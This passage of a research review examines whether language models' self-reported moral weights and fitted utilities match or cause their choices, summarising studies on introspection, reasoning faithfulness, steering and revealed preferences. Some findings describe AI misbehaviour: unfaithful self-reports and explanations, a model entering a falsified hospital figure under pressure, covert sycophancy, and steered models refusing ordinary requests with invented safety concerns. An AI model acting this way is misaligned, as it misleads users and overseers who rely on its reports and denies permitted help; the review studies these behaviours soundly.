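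### Newer models and different sizes

A model can follow a set of weights in its choices and still report them wrongly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, using open models from the Qwen3 family with reasoning off. All five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose according to the random weights, with correlations of about 0.9. Only the largest began to report those weights accurately. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models became negatively correlated with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues don't know why.

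In a more carefully tuned version of the largest model, accurate reports appeared long after accurate choices.

| Stage of training | Choices and intended weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The 0.83 figure is closer to a best case than a typical one, because Atkinson and colleagues selected the training settings partly for accurate reports. They also did 15 training runs on two Gemma 4 models. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model produced both accurate choices and accurate reports. In every other run with accurate choices, the correlation between reports and choices was 0.3 or lower.

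Before this training, all but the smallest Qwen3 model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the reports and the choices both followed common sense. If so, a model's reports may look accurate only when its choices are the ones people would expect. The reports could fail when a model has an unusual preference, which is when they are most needed.

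Reasoning may make a model's reports more accurate. When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason during testing, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, with no early collapse. However, they checked only one training run.

They also found evidence that accurate reports come from the same source as the choices. They estimated how much each part of the network's newly trained components contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models without them. The two groups overlapped, so a low similarity isn't enough to conclude that a particular model's report is wrong.

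### What reports can and can't replace

The results of Freedman and Toni and of Plunkett and colleagues are compatible, because a model's report can contain real information about its weights and still be too imprecise to replace measuring them. In the painful-truth example, the advice changes when the weight on honesty passes 0.6. A model could correctly report that honesty counts for more than kindness whether its weight on honesty was 0.55 or 0.65, but those two weights lead to opposite advice.

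Longer descriptions don't necessarily solve the problem. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to describe themselves in up to 2,000 words. They then gave each description to other models as instructions and measured how closely those models' choices matched the choices of the model that wrote it. The test used 110 questions, including eight about ethics and 19 about whose interests should count.

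On a scale where 1 means identical choices, a model matched a fresh copy of itself at 0.979 and unrelated models at about 0.89. Giving the other models its self-description did not improve their match on average. Giving them a list of its actual answers raised the match to between 0.955 and 0.960, so they could imitate it when they had the right information.

Models can describe preferences that they have been given in writing. When Babu and colleagues gave a model an explicit policy to follow, its description of itself improved other models' match with its choices by 0.185, nearly as much as the policy text did (0.198). But copying a written policy is easier than describing preferences that nobody has written down, and the other models also started further from the choices made under the policy, which left more room to improve. The study tested prose rather than numerical weights, so it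 only indirectly supports the case against relying on self-reports.

None of the studies that fitted weights to a model's choices and then asked the model to report them used moral dilemmas. The drug and policy choices involved safety and public welfare, but Freedman and Toni asked only which option would produce the better outcome. Plunkett and colleagues and Atkinson and colleagues used the tastes of fictional characters.

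The closest evidence on moral choices concerns verbal explanations rather than numerical weights. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help predict their behaviour on a set of tasks that includes Moral Machine dilemmas, which are about whom a self-driving car should spare. The explanations don't always match later choices, though. GPT-5.2 wrote that staying on course is generally better than swerving, then chose against that principle in a related case. Claude Haiku 4.5 called one dilemma artificial and wrote that it had picked an answer arbitrarily to comply with the format, in which case there may be no weight to report.

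In a task about predicting people's incomes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention race or marital status in its explanation, yet changed its prediction when those details changed. Such omissions may be more likely with moral choices, because models learn from text that contains a lot about which features ought to count in them. A model could repeat those principles accurately and still leave out a feature that affects its choice, such as a patient's nationality.

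## Do written scores cause the choice that follows?

A model could report its weights accurately and still choose without using the numbers it writes. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend a painful truth. The model gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3, calculates a total of 6.5 for telling the friend and 5.5 for the alternative, and advises the user to tell. The scores could match the advice for three reasons. The model may have worked out the advice from the scores, it may have settled on the advice first and written scores to match, or something else, such as a general leaning towards frankness, may have produced both.

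A score written after the choice can't have caused it, and one written before the choice might not have either. A model processes the whole question before writing its first word, and its internal activity may already favour one option by then.

All three explanations predict that scores and choices will agree, so researchers can only tell them apart by intervening. In this example, they could change both weights to 0.5, keep the question and ratings the same, and let the model finish its answer. If the model relies on the weights, it should now advise softening the truth, which would score 6.5 against 5.5 for the other option. In a second experiment, they could impose the choice by starting the model's answer with one option, then ask for the scores.

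| Explanation | Edit the scores, then let the model choose | Impose the choice, then ask for scores |
|---|---|---|
| The scores drive the choice | Choice changes | Scores stay the same |
| The choice drives the scores | Choice stays the same | Scores change |
| A common source drives both | Choice stays the same | Scores stay the same |

The edit has to be large enough to change which option scores highest. At a weight of 0.65, telling the truth still does, so even a model that relied entirely on the weight would give the same advice. Researchers also have to remove the old totals, or the model could base its advice on those instead. The scores may affect some choices and not others, since a model with a mild leaning might rely on them only when the options are close.

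### Necessary and sufficient steps

Zhao and colleagues look for decorative steps by testing a model's written reasoning one sentence at a time. They cut off the reasoning after a sentence, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning. Then they change the numbers in that sentence by up to 3 and measure the probability again. If a sentence has no numbers, they usually delete it instead.

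They do this twice. The first time, they leave the earlier sentences intact, which tests whether the sentence is necessary. The second time, they also change the numbers in the earlier sentences, which tests whether the sentence is sufficient to lead the model to its answer without their support. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

Here *N* is the change in probability in the first test and *S* is the change in the second. If altering a sentence lowers the probability from 95% to 91% in the first test and from 60% to 24% in the second, its score is (0.04 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.20. The first test alone would have given it a score of only 0.04, because the earlier sentences already contained much of the same information.

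Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, which means an average change of at most half a percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6 35B wrote were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super. All three are open models that reason at length. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, so a written calculation can have almost no effect on the answer it appears to produce.

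The other tasks were also mathematics, apart from a set of commonsense questions, and none were moral dilemmas, so the percentages can't be carried over to moral scores. In mathematics, a model can often do without a particular step and still reach the correct answer by another route. A moral dilemma may have no single correct answer, so the written scores could affect the choice more, or they could affect it less if the choice is largely settled before the model starts writing.

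### Editing the scores themselves

No published study seems to have edited a model's written moral score and then checked whether the model's choice changed. The occlusion tests on drug and policy choices hid features of the options instead of editing scores. The closest test is *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), which had 12 open models fill in a structured checklist before giving a final answer, with reasoning mode off in the Qwen3 models.

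In one task, the model marked six to eight points in a student's chemistry answer as true or false and added up their weights to give a grade. Somov and colleagues flipped some of these marks and asked for the grade again. Because the grade is a sum, each edited list has exactly one correct grade. In other tasks, the models checked a claim by answering sub-questions about it, or predicted a program's output by tracing its steps. The table shows how often the final answer matched the model's own list and how often it matched the edited one.

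| Model | Grading, own list | Grading, edited list | Fact-checking, own list | Fact-checking, edited list | Code, own list | Code, edited list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 81% | 74% | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 86% | 85% | 60% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 83% | 45% | 12% | 74% | 17% |

Somov and colleagues conclude that such lists influence answers but don't reliably control them. Their main measure requires the model's answers to match its own list before the edit and the edited list after it. In grading, Qwen3 32B matched its own list 85% of the time, the edited list 86%, and both 75%. If it made independent errors in adding up the scores before and after the edit, it would match both about 73% of the time (0.85 × 0.86), close to the observed rate. The larger models therefore seem to have used the scores they wrote in grading.

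The Qwen models often ignored the edits in the other two tasks, probably because they didn't need the list. Without it, the 12 models got an average of 82% of the fact-checking verdicts right, but 27% of the grades. A moral choice is probably more like fact-checking than grading, because a model can pick an option directly from the description of a dilemma, as it does whenever researchers ask for a single letter.

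Telling the models that someone might have altered the list, and that they should give the list priority, had mixed effects. The share of cases in which Qwen3 8B matched both lists rose from 52% to 63% in grading but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Having the model pass its list to an external program that calculated the answer worked more reliably, and nearly closed the gap for most models. A program that totals moral ratings and weights would likewise guarantee that they affect the decision, but any instability in the ratings and weights would affect it too.

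An experiment on moral scores would have to present the edited score as the model's own, because a model might treat the same score differently if it appeared to come from someone else. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when that answer was shown as its own. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. In that case, the first model changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

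Reading a model's moral reasoning can't replace the experiment. *MoReBench* (2025) scores such reasoning against criteria written by experts. It gives credit for assigning weights or priorities to the moral considerations in a case, and for reaching a conclusion that follows from the reasoning. A model could meet both criteria by choosing weights to suit a conclusion it had already reached.

### Reasons before and after a decision

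Nobody has edited moral scores, but researchers have varied whether a model writes its reasons before or after its choice. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save to more than 50 models, none using a built-in reasoning mode. They prompted the models either to reason step by step and then decide, or to decide and then explain.

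Samway and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the models' reasons into 16 types, a method they call MoralLens. Eight types are consequentialist (they appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved), and eight are deontological (they appeal to duties or principles, such as treating everyone equally). On a scale from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist), the models averaged 0.05 when they reasoned before choosing and 0.23 when they explained their choice afterwards.

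The order also changed the choices. When one group was larger, the models saved it 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% if they decided first. Since the researchers set the order, this is good evidence that writing out reasoning first affects moral choices, though it doesn't show that any particular reason made the difference.

MoralLens counts future contributions to society as an outcome, so an appeal to outcomes could justify saving one doctor over five criminals. This may be why the explanations appealed more to outcomes when the choices saved fewer people. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely on associations with traits such as status, then construct a justification. A simpler possibility is that the reasons differ because the choices do. Saving the doctor requires a different argument from saving the five, whether the model writes the argument before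 or after choosing.

Reasons written before the choice were also more strongly correlated with it than reasons written afterward. This correlation is between models. Those that mentioned the number of lives more often also saved the larger group more often. The same pattern would appear if a common source produced both the reasons and the choices, and Samway and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causality.

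In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found direct evidence that such a source can exist. They asked Qwen2.5 14B to support or oppose 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and to rate them from 0 to 9. The main direction in which the model's internal activity varied had a correlation of 0.89 with its final decision, and the directions from the two formats were similar. Steering the model along this direction, by adding a pattern to its activity as it ran, raised or lowered the ratings. It also shifted the model's yes-no and numerical judgments of whether news headlines were positive.

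Steering changed the model's written reasoning as well. When Lu and colleagues steered it towards agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that *i* comes before *h* and then gave the wrong answer. The steering had produced both the reason and the answer, even though the reason came first. Because the steering was artificial, this result doesn't establish how often a model's ordinary reasoning is shaped the same way. But it shows that asking for scores before a choice doesn't guarantee that the choice depends on them.

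### Weights supplied by the user

Users can also tell a model which values to prioritize. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, tested whether models follow such instructions, using 1,730 dilemmas and 20 models, none of them reasoning models. Each dilemma set one value against another, such as truth against loyalty. After a model chose, they told it that the opposing value was more important and asked it to choose again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched 83% of the time, Llama 3 70B 78% and GPT-4o 71%.

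Most of this was a response to the instruction, since swapping the order of the two actions changed only about 4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices. The models complied far less when they had to infer the priority from examples, and the best result was 44%. Compliance also depended on the values, and was nearly perfect for truth versus loyalty but only about 60% for the individual versus the community. Ranking two values is an easy case. In Mahajan and colleagues' study, instructions to follow a ranking of 16 values often made choices less consistent with that ranking.

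Yuan and colleagues' instructions contained no numbers, but Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave models numerical weights in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They listed 60 values that people and models had invoked when judging everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. For each prompt, they drew a short profile from the list, such as three values with weights adding up to 1, and asked the model to use it to judge whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. They were more likely to draw values that people had invoked in similar dilemmas.

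The profiles brought the models' judgments closer to people's. With them, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best method without them, which pooled several models. In the dilemmas that divided people most, the difference fell from 31 points to 5.

This doesn't show that the models used the weights. The models received many different profiles for each dilemma, and varied prompts tend to produce varied verdicts, which are needed to match a divided public. Variety alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because profiles based on six broad moral categories brought none, but the names of the more specific values could have caused it without the weights. To test the effect of the weights, researchers would have to keep the same three values, change only the numbers, and see whether the verdicts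 shift in proportion.

Models can follow a rule and still mishandle its numbers. *EDIT* (2026) tested models that grade answers against a mark scheme. When the researchers shifted the scheme's bands, the models' scores moved by close to the right amount. When they rescaled the total points, every system's scores changed by at least 50% too much or too little on average. *EDIT* suggests that the graders were anchored to absolute numbers of points.

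Even a model that followed supplied weights perfectly might ignore the weights it writes itself. A supplied weight is an instruction, which models are trained to follow, and it comes from outside, so it can't be a by-product of the model's own leaning. A weight the model writes could either affect its choice or only reflect a leaning it already had, and tests with supplied weights don't show which.

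### Preferences inside the network

Researchers have to look inside a model to test whether a fitted utility has a causal role. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* with two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. The models chose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, creative writing and harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to these choices using Mazeika and colleagues' method, then found a direction in each model's internal activity that predicted the utilities. For tasks left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

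They then steered Gemma by adding this direction to its activity on the words of one task and subtracting it on the words of the other. The chance that Gemma picked the first task ranged from about 1% when steered strongly against it to about 99% when steered strongly towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. So for choices between tasks, something inside Gemma plays roughly the role that a fitted utility describes.

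Similar steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the direction predicted utilities better there than in Gemma. Qwen may therefore represent the preferences internally without using them to choose, a possibility that *Inside the Scorer* (2026) also raises in a study of essay grading. Alternatively, the technique may not suit Qwen's design, which activates only part of the network for each word.

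Steering also changed the ratings Gemma wrote. When Gilg and colleagues asked it to rate its willingness to do something from 1 to 10, it wrote 0 under strong steering in one direction and 12 under strong steering in the other. The rating and the choices therefore partly share a cause. But the steering that raised the rating did not always make Gemma do what the user asked. In other examples, it refused ordinary requests under strong steering in either direction. It invented safety concerns when steered toward low ratings and treated the work as beneath it when steered toward high ones.

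A model's written score may not match the internal quantity that causes its choices, because the model has to convert that quantity into a number. Suppose a model's internal activity favours telling the painful truth and causes it to advise doing so. The activity isn't measured in units of honesty or points out of ten, and any written weight for honesty above 0.6 would fit the advice. The wording of the question can then change the score, as it did in Huang's tests of moral ratings.

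Written scores and internal directions may also measure different things. Lu and colleagues' direction tracked agreement with plain facts, such as the order of letters, as well as approval of moral statements. Gilg and colleagues' direction also separated true statements from false ones, and it represents how favourably the model treats a whole task. A written weight of 0.7 on honesty describes one consideration within a decision, and neither study looked for a separate internal quantity corresponding to such a weight. Gilg and colleagues also found that several unrelated directions could track the same preferences, so there may be no single internal number to compare with a written one.

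## Do the numbers predict behaviour outside the questionnaire?

People who rely on a model's moral scores usually want to know what it will do when nobody is asking it for scores. Researchers have tested this with tasks that vary in how closely they resemble the original question. The most similar tests use more questions in the same format. Others look at the advice a model gives, the requests it refuses, the decisions it makes, the tasks it picks and the quality of its work. The scores generally predict behaviour less well as the tests become less like the original question. Several of the tests involve no conflict between moral values.

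### More questions of the same kind

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with reasoning turned off. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The lowest figure for any model and group of outcomes was 88.9%.

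Many of these choices were easy. A choice could be between 1,000 lives and one, and the utilities nearly always rose with the number of lives. Accuracy was lowest for policies (92.1%), which have no numbers to compare. The 94.4% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about close choices, such as those between lives in two countries.

A model's ranking can also stay much the same when the question takes a different form. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed leading models with their reasoning kept to a minimum. The models compared 72 potential donation recipients in pairs, each time picking the one with "the most positive impact on the world". They also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list. For every model, the ranking from the pairs and the ranking from the list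 had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92.

These rankings are judgments of how much good each recipient does, though Slama and colleagues call them preferences. They are moral in a broad sense, but the models did not have to trade one value off against another.

### Advice and refusals

The models also gave advice in separate conversations, without being told to act on their earlier judgments. In some, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. The models' advice closely matched their earlier rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. In others, the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, and the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

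This is good evidence that the rankings predict advice, but the advice task was very similar to the original question. In both tasks, the model had to answer with one of two names and no explanation, and the $100,000 request included an instruction to give more to "more useful" recipients. The pairwise judgments matched the pairwise advice better than the models' own ranked lists did. That comparison is rough because the lists covered only half the recipients, but it suggests that a shared format helps prediction as much as a shared subject does.

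The models often declined to give advice, so Slama and colleagues made them begin their answers with a statement of compliance. They also ran the $1,000 question without this technique and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the recipients ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of the models called the donation a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients, but in 96% to 99% for the highest-ranked quarter.

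Those correlations use each recipient's total over many requests. For a single request, the rankings of the two recipients explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts. A ranking can therefore help predict which recipients will attract the most refusals, but not reliably whether the next request will succeed. The ranking may not cause the refusals, since being controversial could lead to both a low ranking and more refusals for an organisation.

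### Decisions about harm

Medical decisions come closer to a moral trade-off, because a doctor has to weigh the harm of missing an illness against the harm of a false alarm. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Each model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient was ill.

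Yamin and colleagues then fitted the costs that best explained the decisions. If the probability of illness is *p*, the expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: *p* × cost of a missed illness

defer: cost of deferring

Suppose *p* is 20%, and the penalties are 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. Diagnosing then has an expected penalty of 0.8. If the penalty for a missed illness is 2, ruling the illness out has an expected penalty of 0.4, so the model should rule it out. If the penalty for a missed illness is 10, that rises to 2, and the model should defer. The decision therefore depends on the exchange rate between the two harms, which is the ratio of the penalty for a missed illness to the penalty for a false alarm.

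The models also stated the costs they would use, once for the task in general and once for specific cases. The table shows how often each set of costs implied the decision the model actually made.

| Model | Stated costs, in general | Stated costs, specific case | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
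| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

All the models tended to rate a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. But Yamin and colleagues scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they had used for the fitting, which gave those costs an advantage. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, and a fit can match that pattern by setting the cost of deferral near zero.

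Predicting what happens when the prompt changes is a harder test for the fitted costs. When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the fitted costs helped to predict how much the decisions would improve (a correlation of 0.56). When they gave the models the true probability of illness instead, the predictions failed (a correlation of −0.26). Seeing a probability made the models more decisive, so their choices implied a higher cost of deferring. A cost ratio fitted under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another, even for the same patients.

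Pressure can also lead a model to choose against its own judgment. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, described a situation to small open models and asked which option was right. In a separate request, each model took the place of the person in the situation and chose an option. In one scenario, Dana's hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, if the average emergency wait is below thirty minutes. The real average is thirty-eight. OLMo 3 7B judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but in Dana's place it entered twenty-nine in 20 of 32 tries.

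OLMo chose an option it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. Llama 3.1 8B also acted against its judgments, but the test detected no gap between judgment and choice in Tulu 3, Qwen 2.5 7B or GPT-OSS 20B. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model, so the difference between them must come from later training. The models could reason before judging but had to choose an action by answering with a single letter. When OLMo and Llama 3.1 8B reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices came closer to their judgments. The study used judgments rather than scores, but a rating of Dana's options would presumably have given the same wrong prediction.

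### From questionnaires to games

In games, a model's choices affect another player. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether preferences measured by questionnaire carry over to them. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B a set of 15 choice tests, most of them established tests from economics and psychology. The same models also played three games that set their own earnings against those of a partner and against the environment. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, the researchers described preferences in both settings with the formula

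U = *m*[(1 − *a*)X + *a*Y] − *q*|X − Y| + *e*E

Here X is the model's earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* apply to money, equality and the environment. The altruism parameter *a* runs from 0, when only the model's own earnings count, to 1, when only the partner's do.

In the choice tests, all three models had an *a* of about 0.5, so they valued a gain about equally whoever received it. But in every game, *a* was close to zero. The weight on the environment was high in the tests but lower in the games, and near zero for all three models in a game where players could exhaust a shared resource.

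This difference can reverse a decision. In one of the games, players decide how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.4 to the model and 0.8 to the partner, and leave equality and the environment aside. If *a* is 0.5, a contributed token is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 to the model and a kept token is worth 0.5, so the model should contribute. If *a* is 0, the values are 0.4 and 1, so it should keep the token.

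Abels and colleagues checked whether the gap mattered in practice by using the choice tests to predict play in the final round, where a model has no later rounds to plan for. All three models earned more for themselves in every game than predicted. Parameters fitted to one game still helped predict play in the others, so a model's behaviour in games may be fairly consistent even though the questionnaires don't capture it.

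The models may also have been less generous in the games because their partner was a computer program following a rule that the prompt disclosed. Someone who would share money with a person might feel no duty to share tokens with a program. The gap narrowed when the prompt described what the model should value. The fitted preferences then broadly matched the description in both settings, with correlations of 0.83 in the tests and 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. But models told to value only the environment gave it an average weight of just 0.42 in the shared-resource game, where the target was 1.

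*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also reports a weak match between questionnaire values and decisions in described scenarios, for ten models and for people.

### Tasks the model has to do

A choice of task has a direct consequence if the model then has to do the task. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave such choices to 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nine of the models always reasoned, nine never did, and two adjusted their reasoning to the task. Each model named its choice on the first line of its answer and then started the task. For long professional tasks, the researchers cut the answer off after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this would happen.

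When models could do a shorter or a longer version of the same task, they usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of similar length, such as writing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference, and their choices among questions to answer were less circular. But six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would pick it at least 76% of the time when two questions were equally attractive.

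Two of the results concern morality. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgment. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. The second effect was 310 Elo points, so a model would choose an otherwise similar question without that drawback about 86% of the time. This behaviour resembles the choice between honesty and kindness, but avoiding a question is different from softening the truth, so a model that values honesty highly could still prefer an easier conversation.

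These experiments show that choices with consequences have a stable structure, but they don't test whether an earlier score predicts them. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this. Models rated their motivation for single tasks, then chose between two tasks in a separate session and carried out the one they picked. The more a model's ratings favoured one task, the more likely it was to choose it. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task was rated 12 points higher on average than the other. This is direct evidence that a stated number can predict a choice the model has to act on. However, the ratings were about doing the tasks themselves, and the choices didn't involve moral values.

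### Better work for a preferred outcome

The test furthest from the questionnaire is whether a model performs better when success would bring about something it ranks highly. Slama and colleagues gave their five models yes-no questions about short texts. A correct answer would win the user $1,000 to donate to one of the 72 recipients. Two models were more accurate when they had ranked the recipient higher, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third was less accurate when it had ranked the recipient higher, and this was statistically significant in one of the two sets of questions. The other two showed no clear relationship.

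The correlation of 0.64 measures how closely accuracy followed the ranking, not how much accuracy changed. For that model, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the lowest-ranked recipients to 89.5% for the highest. Refusals were just as mixed. One model refused more often for recipients it had ranked lower, another for those it had ranked higher, and the others refused too rarely to judge or showed no clear pattern. On longer tasks involving web research and computer security, the researchers found no significant effect of the recipient, but they compared only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

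Zhou and Ackerman tested the same idea on work whose quality can vary more. Seven models wrote essays, summaries of research proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged the entries without being shown which outcome each would fund.

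The table shows how often the first version won, leaving out ties.

| First version | Second version | First version won |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Highly ranked outcome | Treatment at a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Urged to make a great effort | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" | Told it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

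The 51.2% win rate is indistinguishable from chance (margin of error 48.7% to 53.6%). There could still be a small effect, but not one as large as the effect of calling the model "world-class". None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably raise the win rate either, although it was highest (57.3%) in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

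The judges could detect better work when the models produced it. Urging the models to try harder lengthened their reports on technical failures by an average of 66 words and made the proposed remedies more concrete. Promising a highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one changed the length by less than two words.

### Does a preference have to be an incentive?

Fitting a utility to a model's answers doesn't show that the model will work harder for the outcomes it ranks highly. A conscientious translator may care far more about saving 1,000 people than about saving one and still translate equally well for either cause. Developers train models to be helpful whatever the user's purpose, which could have the same effect. And if extra effort has no downside for a model, saving even one life is reason enough to do its best, so the prospect of saving more couldn't improve its work.

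The models weren't already doing their best, so the last of these arguments doesn't explain the result. They did better when urged to try harder than when the prompt promised treatment at a children's hospital, while promising highly ranked outcomes worked no better than the hospital prompt.

The comparison with urging is still imperfect. Urging is an instruction, so it shows that the work could improve, but not that a promised outcome could improve it. The harmful outcomes are better evidence that outcomes can affect the work, because they appeared in the same kind of prompt and made the work worse. But Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that training had probably taught models to reject, so the poorer work may have been a milder form of refusal, even though they removed outright refusals.

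Most likely, a model's work can suffer when the purpose is clearly objectionable, but is largely unaffected by how the model ranks acceptable purposes. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent rankings shouldn't count as evidence of goals that drive behaviour. Their evidence supports this for effort on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the rankings are irrelevant when the model has to choose between the outcomes, such as when someone asks it which patients to treat first.

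### Which uses the evidence supports

| Use of the number | Support | Main evidence | Moral trade-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict more choices in the same format | Strong, except perhaps in close cases | Zhou and Ackerman | Yes, between lives and between policies |
| Predict which recipients a model will recommend | Strong | Slama and colleagues | No, only judgments of how much good each does |
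| Predict refusals to give advice | Moderate for totals, weak for a single request | Slama and colleagues | No |
| Predict how a model weighs two medical errors | Moderate for fitted costs, weak for most stated ones | Yamin and colleagues | Yes, with hypothetical patients |
| Predict how a model shares gains in a game | Weak from questionnaires, better from other games | Abels and colleagues | Yes, with tokens |
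| Predict which task a model will choose and do | Moderate for stated motivation | *Motivation in Large Language Models* | No |
| Predict how well a model will work | Little or none | Slama and colleagues; Zhou and Ackerman | Only in the promised outcomes |

A company whose chatbot recommends charities could reasonably use a fitted ranking to check for bias, because the ranking is so similar to the advice. The ranking is much weaker evidence that the chatbot will do worse work for the charities at the bottom. A hospital could not rely on a model's statement that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm. It would have to examine the model's decisions, using the prompt that doctors will use.

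None of these studies tested whether a model's stated weight on a moral value, such as 0.7 for honesty, predicted its behaviour in a later task. Someone who wants to know whether a model will soften painful truths in the letters it drafts would do better to have it draft letters conveying more and less painful truths, then estimate the weight from those letters.
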